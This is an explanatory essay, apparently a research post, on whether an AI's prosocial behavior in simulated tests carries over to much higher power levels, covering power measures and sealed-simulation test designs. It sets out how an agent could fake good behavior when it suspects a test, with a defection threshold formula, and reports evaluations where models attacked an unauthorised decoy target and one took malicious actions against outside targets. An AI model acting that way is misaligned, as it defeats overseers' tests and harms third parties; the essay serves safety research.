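# Extrapolating prosocial behavior from tested power levels to untested ones

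## What has to be predicted, and why power might change it

Prosocial behavior means helping others, or refraining from harming them, at some sacrifice to oneself. Some AI safety researchers hope to build artificial agents that learn to behave this way, much as most people come to care about those around them. One way to check such a design is to raise learning agents in a simulated world, give some of them power over others, and record how they treat the weaker ones. Suppose an agent treats weaker agents well in every test. A deployed system with the same design could come to hold far more power over people than any agent held over others in the simulation, perhaps so much that no one could stop it. Designers considering such a system need to know what they can conclude from the tests about how it would behave.

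An agent's designers have to extrapolate from the tested range, the power levels at which someone has observed the agent's behavior, to the target range, the levels that the deployed system could hold. Power here means how much more one agent can do to others than they can do to it. If the target range lay inside the tested range, the designers could look up what happened. When it lies far above, they need some reason to believe that the behavior carries over, and a clean test record is not enough by itself.

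We might expect power to matter more than, e.g., the size of the simulated world, because power can remove some causes of good behavior. One agent may share food with a weaker neighbor because the neighbor could otherwise rouse the others against it. Another may share because it dislikes seeing the neighbor go hungry. As long as the neighbor can retaliate, both agents share, and an observer who counts only acts of sharing cannot tell them apart. Once the neighbor can no longer retaliate, the first agent has lost its reason to share and may begin to defect, i.e., to gain at the expense of others when it could have spared them.

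### Reward functions and brain-like AGI

The designs in question use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. At each step the agent observes its situation and acts, and a rule in the source code, called the reward function, scores the result. The learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to higher reward, immediately or later, become more likely. In a simple game, the reward function might give one point for each coin and subtract ten for falling into a pit, and the agent would have to learn how to jump on its own. The programmer therefore influences the agent's aims indirectly, because its habits and aims develop from both the reward function and its experience. Two agents with identical reward functions can turn out differently if one was trained among equals and the other among agents it could coerce.

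Steven Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) addresses this problem for a hypothetical "brain-like" artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI is an AI with the broad competence of a human mind, and a brain-like one would use the same kinds of learning algorithms as the human brain. Byrnes classes it as actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. One component chooses what to do, another estimates the long-run reward, and a learned model of the world lets the system plan ahead. Programmers can choose any reward function they like, and Byrnes considers this by far their most important way to intervene.

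On this view, people have a reward function too. Byrnes, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), describes it as having dozens of terms, such as that pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. He proposes that the social terms come from a circuit around a few small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, but the cell groups remain a hypothesis. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains the same picture to general readers: one part of the brain learns over a lifetime, and a mostly hardwired "steering" part supplies the goals and reward signals. An engineer could arguably do without the anatomy if a fairly compact set of reward terms really does lead, through learning, to compassion and respect for norms.

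Byrnes starts from human drives, reasoning that if people can do things that lead to a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too, and that if people can't, the outlook is bad whatever anyone builds. Nobody yet knows what code would produce good motivations, but humans are at least an example of a learning system that sometimes acquires them. Byrnes's scenario also leaves little time to look for alternatives, because a research group already has a working brain-like AGI that pursues its reward with indifference to human welfare, and other groups will probably have their own within a year or two. Byrnes further assumes that a superintelligence that wanted to disempower humanity could do it, so the range of power levels over which behavior must be predicted extends about as high as it can.

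He does not want a faithful copy of human instincts. Those instincts have so far operated in human bodies and cultures, at human speed, and they may produce different behavior in a machine that shares none of these conditions. They also include bloodlust and status-seeking, which few people would want to reproduce.

### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Two of the social terms in Byrnes's account are candidates for an AGI's reward function. One is Sympathy Reward, which is positive when an agent thinks that someone it regards as a friend feels pleasure, and negative when it thinks the friend feels displeasure. For example, a woman is glad to hear that an old friend has recovered from an illness, although she gains nothing by it. With learning, this reward grows into a general desire to see one's friends happy.

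Approval Reward has the same structure but applies when the other person is thinking about the agent itself. A man who helps a neighbor carry a sofa upstairs enjoys the neighbor's thanks, and he would be embarrassed if the neighbor learned that he had scratched the sofa and kept quiet. Approval Reward leads people to want credit and avoid blame and, according to Byrnes, to take pride in a certain self-image, and so follow norms they have internalized.

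Both rewards have sign-flipped versions for enemies, which produce pleasure in an enemy's suffering and a readiness to pick fights. Byrnes thinks programmers can and should leave these out. But he doesn't think Sympathy Reward would be enough alone. An AGI that wanted only to raise human pleasure might keep everyone permanently drugged. In humans, Approval Reward counters this tendency by encouraging respect for what people actually prefer. Byrnes admits that the effects of Approval Reward are harder to reason through than those of Sympathy Reward, and that the effects of combining them are even harder.

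Neither definition mentions power, but power can still affect the agent's behavior through what the agent learns. A very powerful agent may seldom meet anyone whose disapproval has consequences for it, and Byrnes has argued both that Approval Reward would survive this and that it would not. As for sympathy, Byrnes observes that people constantly decide, mostly without noticing, whether to empathize with someone or shut them out, and that the decision depends a good deal on which feels better. An agent that benefits from those with less power would have an ongoing motive to shut them out.

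Sympathy can also fail because the agent never counted the weaker party as someone to sympathize with, as most people feel nothing for bacteria. An experimenter testing power could easily mistake this for an effect of power. If the experimenter makes the weak agents both weaker and stranger, and the strong agent turns on them, the experimenter can't tell which change caused it.

### A test that raises an agent's power

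A social reward specification is a proposed reward function meant to make a learning agent care about others, such as some version of Sympathy Reward plus Approval Reward. To test it, experimenters let agents with this reward function grow up in a simulated world, where they learn most of their behavior from dealing with one another. Some agents depend on others, as an infant depends on a parent for food. Because these dependents can neither repay kindness nor punish wrongs, prudence is a weaker explanation for kindness toward them than for kindness toward an equal. It is still a possible explanation, since third parties may be watching.

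The experimenters then raise the agents' power in steps, for example by giving an agent more computing power than its neighbors or control of a resource that the neighbors need. At each step they count how often the agent defects, which gives a defection rate for every power level tested. They can also strengthen or weaken the social terms of the reward function to look for settings at which good behavior continues at every step.

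People have attempted parts of this. In *All of Gunnar_Zarncke's Comments + Replies*, Gunnar Zarncke reports that he and two collaborators started a project to simulate "instinct-cued learning" in a toy world, and that he expected to need funding for runs with somewhat larger neural networks. Jacob Cannell has proposed a more ambitious project, raising agents in sealed simulated worlds.

### The 2022 exchange

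The worry about power and the idea of testing it this way both appear in a September 2022 discussion that followed Cameron Berg's *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* (2022), a proposal similar in spirit to Byrnes's. Berg noticed that many AI safety plans keep a human in the loop to judge what an AI does, and inferred that something in human cognition must make people comfortable with this. Few would be comfortable with a psychopath in the role. Berg therefore suggested that researchers use computational neuroscience to work out the algorithms behind human prosocial behavior, then build refined versions of them directly into an AGI.

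Berg foresaw the objection that human values might be far more dangerous in a superintelligence. Berg replied that intelligence and goals vary independently (the orthogonality thesis), and that among humans intelligence has no meaningful correlation with prosocial behavior, or in some studies a weak positive one. A commenter on the post objected that human differences in intelligence are minuscule and only weak evidence about a large increase in capability. Even a brilliant person also lives among people who can sack, sue or outnumber them, so comparing people of different intelligence reveals little about how behavior changes when someone can get away with more.

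Joe Kwon asked whether human prosocial behavior and values take the form they do, and stay stable within a lifetime, only because people evolved and live among many others of roughly equal power (the question also appears in *All of Joe Kwon's Comments + Replies*). Berg replied that the relationship was interesting, admitted to not having thought much about it yet, and drew a comparison with "generous tit for tat," a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A generous tit-for-tat player cooperates, usually answers a defection with a defection, and occasionally forgives. Berg was thinking of the danger to a trusting player when others exploit trust. The game also applies to the stronger player, which is closer to Kwon's question. Tit for tat restrains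 opponents because they expect retaliation, so it does not restrain an opponent too strong to be hurt by it.

Another commenter took the saying that power corrupts as a hint that human social behavior is not very stable as capability increases. On this view, human social instincts alone would not be enough, but a simulation might show where they fail or help engineers make them stable. Elsewhere in the thread, someone argued more bluntly that human prosociality needs roughly equal power levels and quickly goes wrong without them, citing how people treat animals other than pets. A reply outlined the test described above, which would run training with agents that have very different amounts of compute and search for the instinct parameters that keep prosocial behavior stable.

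The human evidence behind the saying is mixed. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* reports studies in which people tend to lose empathy as their influence grows. It also reports that not all powerful people drift toward despotism, and that how people rise to power and what they do with it vary with personality, gender and many other factors. The animal example is harder to interpret, because animals differ from people in kind as well as in power. Every human ruler so far has needed other people's cooperation, so even the worst had less power than a system that no one could stop.

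Historical cases also make it hard to separate several possible causes. In a different exchange, Kwon doubted that people's values stay the same when they gain power. Shoshannah Tekofsky hoped that a minority of people would remain benevolent even with absolute power, but could not think of a way to test this. A reply listed ways the powerful could look corrupt without power having corrupted them. Bad people may seek power more than others do, and corrupt methods may help in getting or keeping it. A simulation has an advantage over history here, because the experimenter can assign power at random. But the reply also raised the possibility that the process of working up to power changes a person's values step by step. A test that grants power outright would miss this effect, and a deployed AI might well gain its power that way.

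### Safe and dangerous inputs

Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) states the problem for advanced AI in general, without assuming social instincts or simulation. Carlsmith calls a situation a dangerous input if it gives the AI a genuine option of going rogue and succeeding. On a safe input the AI has no such option, so its developers can watch it misbehave and correct it. They must get good behavior on dangerous inputs by training and testing on safe ones, a challenge Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes." Testing the AI on a dangerous input takes the same risk the test was supposed to rule out, and developers could not try again after a full loss of control.

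Carlsmith does not think that this alone makes the task hopeless. He is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, even if Bob has never had one. Engineers landed people on the moon without rehearsing the whole mission. An AI also needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every conceivable one. A successful first move to dangerous inputs is evidence for the method behind it, although each later move to a new set of them is a new attempt with the same stakes.

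The designers of a social-instinct AGI would be asking people to trust it without a test, as Bob's friends trust him not to kill them. Their confidence in Bob rests on years of acquaintance and on what everyone knows about people in general. Many people have had the chance to kill a friend, and very few have done it, so Bob's friends are predicting one man's behavior within a range of situations that many others have already faced. There is no comparable population of agents that have held unchecked power over everybody. If Bob were offered that power, his friends would have much less evidence to go on, and they might reasonably become less sure of him.

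Unlike Bob's friends, AI developers can run the same system through an enormous number of safe situations at computer speed, vary one feature at a time, and change the system itself to see what difference it makes. Carlsmith expects that AIs may soon undergo far more behavioral evaluation than people do, even people in positions of great trust. Developers can also study transitions between safe inputs that resemble the move from safe inputs to dangerous ones, for example by raising an agent's power in steps inside a simulation.

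Such a study is much less useful if the AI is faking good behavior. Carlsmith lists as one of the main difficulties that an AI may actively work against its developers' safety efforts. Its good behavior on safe inputs may then be part of a plan for the dangerous ones. Developers may also misjudge the behavior they see, for example by rewarding a lie they failed to detect. As AI becomes more capable, fewer inputs are safe, unless developers find better ways to limit its options. A superintelligence good enough at manipulation might be dangerous to talk to at any length, and one good enough at hacking might be dangerous to run on most available computer systems, even if its developers meant to confine it to a simulated world.

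## Defining power and marking where the tested range ends

A ratio of resources is the obvious scale for experiments that raise an agent's power in steps, but it leaves out how much a neighbor depends on the agent and whether anyone else would notice if the agent refused to share. At r = 10, the agent holds ten times as much food as its neighbor. If it refuses to share, a neighbor with a garden loses little, while one without a garden starves. A trend plotted against r from 10 to 100 to 1,000 would therefore mix situations in which the agent has quite different reasons to behave well.

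Political scientists have struggled with this since at least the 1950s. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, defined A's power over B as a change in probability:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B does something if A tries to bring it about, and p₂ is the probability if A does not. Dahl imagined a student whose chance of reading a book over the holidays rises from 1% to 99% if the professor threatens to fail him, so M = 0.98. M cannot exceed 1. Dahl thought that comparing two people's power also required considering which actions each can affect and how many people respond. He could bring ten students to a Friday examination almost without fail, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He saw no valid way to decide whether he or the police had more power.

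Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, compared five formal definitions of power, including Dahl's, and found at least four distinct meanings. Suppose three people have equal influence over a joint decision but no influence over one another. The Shapley-Shubik voting index gives each of them a power of 1/3. Georg Karlsson defined person i's power over person j as the highest reward that i can cause j to receive minus the lowest, so under his definition all three have zero power. Riker pointed out that the two measures can move in opposite directions, because people may unite against someone who can punish them. An experimenter who arms the strong agent might therefore increase its power over each neighbor but reduce its control over outcomes.

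### Six parts of power

Separating power into at least six parts seems useful for predicting defection. Most people think of power as control over outcomes and resources, but another part is the chance of being detected and punished. A prison guard controls nearly every hour of a prisoner's day but may have to answer to an inspector, while a pickpocket in a crowd controls very little but will probably get away with stealing. An agent that behaves well out of prudence should respond mainly to the risk of punishment.

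A third part of power is how much others depend on the agent. The lecture notes *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power* give sociologist Richard Emerson's 1962 formula, in which A's power advantage over B equals B's dependence on A minus A's dependence on B. A can therefore gain power by needing B less. If an AGI no longer needed people to run its power stations, its advantage over them would grow even if they relied on it no more than before.

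The size of the available gain matters too, since an agent may pass up a small gain and take a large one. If an agent has total control over its neighbors but nothing to gain by harming them, its good behavior is weak evidence about what it would do when tempted.

The range of options covers what the agent can do at all, such as whether it can persuade others, copy itself or change itself. A new option can also alter the other parts of the agent's power. For example, an agent with copies on several computers loses less if someone deletes one of them.

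The last part is how long the power lasts. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only give advice. A number ε represents the share of a person's behavior that follows the advice, and the AI's own messages change it from one round to the next:

ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

In this formula, η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η = 0.2 and δ = 0, a person who starts by following 10% of the advice follows about 71% after five messages and 90% after ten. The AI's power over the person is then partly a result of its own behavior, and an experimenter who measured that power only at the start would greatly underestimate the level it reached.

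Duration can also change which behavior earns an AI the most reward. In an example that Oberman solves exactly, the best policy for an AI rewarded for approval never builds reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds, but does in sessions of sixteen. A trained agent might not switch as sharply as this ideal optimizer. Still, testers who stopped every session at fifteen rounds could run thousands of sessions without seeing the behavior.

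### Three formal measures

AI researchers have proposed several ways to put a number on power. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced "empowerment" in 2005. As Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in *Empowerment* (2013), it is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to what its sensors register later:

Empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′)

A is the action the agent takes in situation s, and S′ is the later state as the agent senses it. The mutual information I(A; S′) is the average number of bits of information S′ gives about A. Empowerment is the maximum of I(A; S′) over all the ways of choosing actions. If each action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can produce. An agent with four levers, each leading to a different result, has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment.

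Empowerment contains no goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a measure called POWER as the ability to achieve a wide range of them:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R is a randomly drawn reward function, and V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from s onward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. E averages over the random draws, and subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot control. Suppose each lever leads to a permanent result, and each result has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. POWER is then the average value of the best result, which is 1/2 with one lever, 2/3 with two and 4/5 with four. These numbers depend on the distribution of rewards, and Turner and colleagues show that a distribution can be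 chosen to give even a dead end the maximum POWER.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, wanted a measure that an AI could use to protect people's power:

W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals g that a person might have. V(s, g) is roughly the probability that the person would achieve g if they pursued it, given their limited knowledge and rationality. An exponent ζ above 1 favors reliable control. With four levers that each achieve a different goal for certain, W is 2 bits, the same as empowerment. The two measures can differ when results are uncertain. If a person instead chooses which of two fair coins to toss, and each of the four possible results is a different goal, then with ζ = 2 the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so W is 0 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit, because each result can come from only one of the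 coins.

The successor paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), keeps the same general formula but derives it from explicit requirements, such as that adding an unreachable goal should not change a person's power. It also takes the model of human behavior as given, whereas the 2025 version builds one from assumptions about habits and limited rationality.

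These differences can reverse a comparison. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a person with four possible goals and three time steps. In one arrangement, the person can flip any one of seven switches, or none, at each step, but no switch affects any of the goals. This allows 8³ = 512 possible histories, so empowerment is 9 bits. In the other arrangement, the person can achieve any of the goals, but empowerment is only about 3.70 bits. The 2026 human-power metric gives 2 bits to the useful controls and has no finite value for the useless ones.

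### Power over someone else

All three measures describe what an agent can bring about, but a test of prosocial behavior concerns what it can do to somebody. The agent's four levers in the earlier example could set the color of its own hut, or they could set its neighbor's food ration at nothing, a third, two thirds or all of what the neighbor needs. The agent can starve someone only in the second case, but each measure has the same value in both. Empowerment is 2 bits, POWER is 4/5, and the human-power metric, applied to the agent, is 2 bits.

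Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, illustrates the same distinction with friends ordering pizza. They are so deferential that each could get any toppings by asking, so each has complete power over the order without having it at another's expense. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

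Restricting what counts as a result partly fixes the problem. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state enter the calculation. If the sensor registers only the neighbor's condition, the hut levers give 0 bits and the food levers still give 2. But this version can't distinguish the power to starve someone from the power to vary their meals, because four slightly different, adequate rations would also give 2 bits.

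Karlsson's definition captures this difference because it uses the other party's rewards. *Mapping Power Relations* (De Luca, 2025) offers a related measure with a fixed scale. It takes j's expected payoff when i tries to help j, subtracts j's expected payoff when i tries to harm j, and averages this difference over what the other players might want. It then divides by the difference in j's payoff between everyone helping j and everyone harming j. If i alone decides how j fares, the result is 1, and more power cannot raise it.

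Experimenters could also apply the human-power metric to the weak agent. If the weak agent can achieve eight goals for certain when the strong agent leaves it alone (3 bits), but only one when the strong agent interferes (0 bits), then the strong agent controls 3 bits of the weak agent's power. Oberman goes further and defines power differently for the person and the AI. The person's power is what they can guarantee for themselves whatever the AI says. The AI's power is how far it can move the world from the course it would have taken without the AI. For someone who fears an AGI's defection, the person's guarantee is arguably more important.

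### What a simulation can and cannot supply

Some parts of power have a natural limit that an experimenter can reach by writing the rules of the simulated world, but others have no limit or depend on features of the real world that the experimenter can't write down. The table also includes intelligence, which isn't one of the six parts but can increase several of them at once.

| Part of power | What a simulation can supply | What a deployed system could hold | Can a test reach the limit? |
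|---|---|---|---|
| Control over outcomes and resources | One agent decides everything that happens to the simulated others | Control of the food, energy, money and weapons that real people need | Yes, over the simulated others |
| Detection and punishment | No witnesses and no means of retaliation | Nobody able to stop or penalize it | Yes, if the agent believes it |
| Others' dependence on the agent | Neighbors that die without its help, while it needs nothing from them | People who rely on it for work, medicine and advice, while it can do without them | Yes in degree, though simulated neighbors have fewer needs |
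| Size of the gain | Nearly all the reward in the simulated world | The resources of a country or a planet | Partly |
| Range of options | Whatever the simulated world permits, with limited copying or self-modification if programmers add it | Persuading real people, spreading to other computers, redesigning itself, and methods nobody has thought of | No |
| Duration | Many lifetimes of small, fast agents | Decades of unchecked rule by a highly capable system | No |
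| Intelligence | Neighbors far less capable than the agent | A system more capable than any that people have tested | The gap, yes; the level, no |

Even simple software can reach the limits at the top of the table. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four language-model agents share a pool of resources, and in some versions one of them is dominant. When the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, the dominant one took as much as 95.5% of what remained in the pool. An experimenter could remove the others' remaining protection and let one agent take everything, with no possibility of punishment. There would then be no higher level of that part of power to extrapolate to, provided the agent understood its position. Its choices depend on how much control it believes it has, which *Active Inference* (2026) calls subjective empowerment, and an agent that suspects it is being tested may believe it has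 little real power.

Gain is harder to classify. Multiplying every reward by a million doesn't help, because the agent's best choice stays the same. The experimenter can instead raise the reward for defecting as far as they like relative to the agent's dislike of harming others. But a real AGI might be tempted by things that have no counterpart in the simulated world, and a larger reward for food would be a poor substitute for them.

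The range of options has no comparable maximum. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent in a small simulated world can have this power, but only over the outcomes its programmers included. An agent with absolute power over a village of fifty simulated farmers has had no opportunity to manipulate an election or design a virus, so its record contains no evidence of whether it would refrain.

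Greater intelligence can add options even when nothing outside the agent changes. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with five possible end states. Ordinary exploration soon finds routes to three, but reaching each of the other two requires one particular action out of an astronomically large number. If rewards are again uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, an agent acting at random has a POWER of 1/2, one that knows the three easy routes has 3/4, and one that knows all five has 5/6. The agent gains power by learning, even though the experimenter's power setting stays the same. Making its neighbors less intelligent would widen the intelligence gap but would not help it find the other two routes.

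Decades in power are hard to simulate quickly for a similar reason. Small agents can live through many simulated generations in an afternoon, but a system as capable as the one a company plans to deploy would need far more computation for each simulated day. It might also keep learning throughout its decades in power, so testers would have to simulate all of them at full capability, in a world rich enough to provide the same experiences.

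### The same deployment, inside and outside the range

Suppose experimenters test an agent that decides, once and for all, which of ten neighbors will have food. The neighbors cannot retaliate or find food elsewhere. The agent feeds all ten in every test, and a company then proposes to let it make the same decision for a million people.

By De Luca's measure, the agent's power over each individual is 1 in both the test and the deployment, so the deployment lies inside the tested range. It lies far outside that range when power is measured by empowerment, because ten yes-or-no decisions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible results, or 10 bits, while a million have 1,000,000 bits, 100,000 times the highest tested level. POWER, with the same evenly distributed rewards as before, rises from about 0.999 to a little under 1, so the gap would hardly be visible on a graph with POWER as the horizontal axis.

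These calculations are all correct, so the choice of measure depends on why the agent feeds its neighbors. If it dislikes each neighbor's hunger separately, its power over each one is plausibly what matters. If its concern fades when there are too many others to think about individually, or if starving a million people would gain it something that starving ten would not, the number of people matters a lot. Experimenters can get a hint by varying the number of neighbors from one to a few thousand and checking whether the defection rate changes, although a constant rate over that range would still leave much larger populations untested.

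Oberman takes a stricter approach, starting from a partial order instead of a single number. One position is at least as powerful as another only if it allows every future that the other allows. This leaves many pairs unranked, such as a rich person who cannot leave the house and a poor one who can travel. By this standard, a deployment would be inside the tested range only if the tested agent could have done everything that the deployed one could do, and no simulation of a village would meet this condition. A formula cannot fill in the missing rankings without further information. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can reliably predict which situation an agent will prefer if nothing is known about its goals. For example, an agent that finds most outcomes acceptable mainly wants the power to rule out the worst, while one that finds most outcomes poor wants the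 power to secure the best.

A workable compromise is to report the tested range separately for each part of power, along with the combinations that the tests covered. The combinations matter because tests can reach extreme levels of each part without ever reaching them together. For example, testers might remove all punishment in short episodes where there is little to gain, and offer enormous gains only in episodes where the neighbors can fight back. They would then never have observed an agent that could take a great deal with nobody able to stop it.

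## Widening the range a simulation can test

Experimenters can close some of these gaps with better tests before they extrapolate. In 2022, Jacob Cannell made the most ambitious proposal, which is to let an agent take over an entire simulated world and watch how it treats the other inhabitants. Less demanding methods change how strong the agent's neighbors are or what the agent believes about its position. Each method tests a higher power level but makes the test somewhat less realistic, and each works only if the agent takes the situation seriously.

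### Cannell's sealed worlds

Cannell calls these worlds simboxes, short for simulation sandboxes. Agents grow up together in a simbox and must cooperate and compete to survive. The simplest simbox would be a text adventure in which agents type commands and a language model describes what happens. Later ones would look more like Minecraft, and the last would be rich enough for agents of about human ability. Most would be fantasy worlds, where magic replaces technology. An agent has the same practical reasons to work out a system of magic as people have to work out chemistry. Designers can also include spells equivalent to nuclear weapons or resurrection without simulating the centuries of industry leading up to them.

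The agents would start out selfish, because Cannell thinks an agent needs a drive for its own empowerment to learn anything complicated. As they grow up, they would learn to predict what others want. Their designers would connect those predictions to the agents' own motivation, so that an adult works to advance other agents' goals or their power to pursue them. If this connection is made too early, the agent may learn poorly or misunderstand others, and if it is made too late, the agent may already be powerful and selfish. Cannell therefore expects scores to fluctuate during childhood and wants many evaluations of each design.

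The agents don't know that their world is a simulation. They have primitive technology and no concept of a computer, and their senses suit their world. An agent raised in a cartoon would see nothing odd about being a cartoon. Cannell also relies on this ignorance for containment. Someone with John von Neumann's talent, born in a village in 400 BCE, might at best have become a Plato, but more likely a farmer. Similarly, a mind design with enormous potential could be safe to run as long as it has learned very little.

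World designers steer agents into situations where an agent's choice matters a lot to others, and random panels of people rate the choice. The researchers combine these ratings and train small AI models to predict them, which lets them score many more runs. Cannell's ratings never reach the agents, whereas in ordinary training from human feedback the ratings change the AI, so it can learn to please or fool the raters. But researchers would still use the ratings to decide which designs to develop further, and over many rounds this could favor designs whose agents merely look good to judges.

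The most promising designs go on to a final test with agents at or perhaps slightly above human level. One agent wins decisive magical power. It can then either give up its own life to resurrect all the others and empower them permanently, or keep permanent power over the world at their expense. Cannell regards this as a stand-in for the choice a real AGI might face between our survival and its own. To help assess the winners, experimenters could run several worlds in parallel, copy the losers out at the end, living or dead, and ask which winner's world they would rather return to.

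This test combines total control, an enormous gain and no one left to punish the winner, a combination that separate tests can easily miss. But the choice seems harsher than necessary, because an agent that would rule kindly but would not die for its subjects has to take the same option as a tyrant. Experimenters could vary how much the ruler must give up to help, from a small part of its wealth to its life, and record the point at which each agent stops helping. They should also assign the winning powers at random in some runs, because a contest may favor agents that are ruthless or good at forming alliances, so its winner may not be typical of the design.

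Cannell hopes to develop "alignment scaling theories" from many runs in increasingly complex worlds. Machine-learning researchers already use scaling laws to predict how well a large model will perform from the results of smaller ones. An alignment scaling theory would predict how altruistic a design will remain after its developers scale it up and release it. Cannell gives no formula or data for such a theory. It would apply to designs more than to individual agents, since developers would usually not release the champion of a fantasy world. They would train a new agent of the same design for the real world, and its training would be very different.

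Cannell's main concern about the worlds themselves is religion. If agents come to believe that a god will judge them after death, even a selfish agent has a reason to be good, and the experimenters can't tell it from an altruistic one. Inspecting its thoughts at every important decision might help but could take too many resources. Many human cultures have come to believe in some kind of judgment in the afterlife, but Cannell takes some hope from Confucianism and the Greek philosophers, and suggests that designers write belief systems without divine judgment. Failing that, the gods could judge people by something unrelated to kindness. In Aztec religion, for example, those who died by drowning or lightning went to a special paradise. An agent with beliefs like these would not expect kindness to improve its afterlife.

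Hardware limits realism too. Cannell estimated that a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 human-level agents at real-time speed or faster, but only if they shared most of their skills, concepts and memories. Such agents would resemble the ruler much more than people would resemble an AGI, and the ruler would probably find it easier to sympathize with them. Designers could instead fill the world with characters generated by the game software. But a ruler that noticed they had no minds would have less reason to spare them, and its cruelty toward them would reveal little about how it would treat people.

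### Cheaper ways to raise the level

An experimenter can stage a victory without changing an agent's real power. The agent receives messages that its rivals have surrendered, its guards disappear, and every door it tries is open. This raises the agent's perceived power, i.e., the power it believes it has, while the experimenter can still stop it at any moment. The method therefore suits agents that are too capable to be allowed a real victory. Unfortunately, more capable agents are also better at checking whether a victory is real. Carlsmith gives the factoring of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, as one example of a situation that developers can't produce for a test. If a tester made up the factors, the AI could multiply them together and see immediately that they were wrong. A staged victory must avoid any claim that the agent can check this way.

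Weakening the neighbors raises the power ratio, r, without making the agent more dangerous. If an agent can do ten times as much to its neighbors as they can do to it, cutting their strength to a hundredth raises r from 10 to 1,000 but gives the agent no new abilities. To keep the neighbors from also becoming too strange to sympathize with, the experimenter could take away their weapons, allies and witnesses but leave their faces, speech and habits alone. A comparison group of neighbors that are strange but can still fight back would help show how much strangeness matters on its own.

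A longer reign gives slow changes time to appear, such as growing contempt for subjects who never object. But even at ten times real-time speed, a thirty-year reign takes three years, and Carlsmith points out that developers may manage only a few trials of anything that lasts many months. Branching simulated worlds, as Cannell plans to do, would help somewhat. Experimenters could save a world on the day an agent takes power and run a hundred continuations from there. They would learn how far the ruler's conduct depends on chance, but one-year continuations would still miss changes that take decades to appear.

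Carlsmith suggests studying harmless transitions that resemble the dangerous one. He assumes that developers have already gotten an AI to follow instructions wherever testing is safe, and have ruled out that it is faking. Some new feature of the dangerous situations might still make it behave badly. But the AI would not be trying to hide this, so the developers could look for the same failure in harmless versions of the change. For example, they could train an agent under constant supervision and then remove the supervision where the worst it can do is damage a copy of some files.

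OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an experiment of roughly this kind. OpenAI gave its models some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which a model must capture a hidden "flag." The testers also put a decoy flag in nearby infrastructure that was easier to break into but that the models had no permission to attack. OpenAI had penalized cheating on other tasks during training but had not built training exercises around decoys like this one. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol seriously attacked the decoy in 55.4% of runs, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

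This is some evidence that Astra's training carried over to an unfamiliar temptation. However, the prize was only a flag, and a model might respond differently to the chance of permanent control over its developers. OpenAI also found a lot of reasoning in these runs about how the test worked, which in Astra's case was mostly about whether the problem was deliberately impossible.

### Perceived power and suspicion

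An agent with absolute power over a simulated world still has little perceived power if it suspects that someone outside can switch the world off. The experimenters then closely resemble the judging gods that Cannell wants to keep out of the agents' religions.

Even slight suspicion can be enough to change what an agent does. Suppose an agent that has no objection to harming others believes there is a probability q that it is in a test. If the situation is real, it gains G by defecting. If it is a test, the experimenters will retrain or delete it, and it loses L. The agent does better by defecting only if

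(1 − q)G > qL, which means q < G/(G + L)

If L is nine times G, the agent behaves well whenever it puts the chance of a test above 10%. The experimenters would see a perfect record from an agent that would turn on people once it put that chance below 10%.

Agents may also become more suspicious that they are being tested as their power increases. An agent with slightly more food than its neighbors has no reason to suspect a test, but one that acquires the whole world after an improbable run of luck might. The defection rate could then fall as the experimenters grant more power because the agents suspect a test, and they might not have that suspicion in a real deployment.

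An agent that suspects it is in a simulation can also behave worse, since it may do things it would never do to real people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, sometimes inventing identities to get harmful code into open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it took malicious actions against outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

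Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. The Institute does not yet know how much this influenced Astra's actions. If Astra attacked only targets it correctly recognized as fake, the result would be less worrying. But in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions.

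### How often models recognize tests

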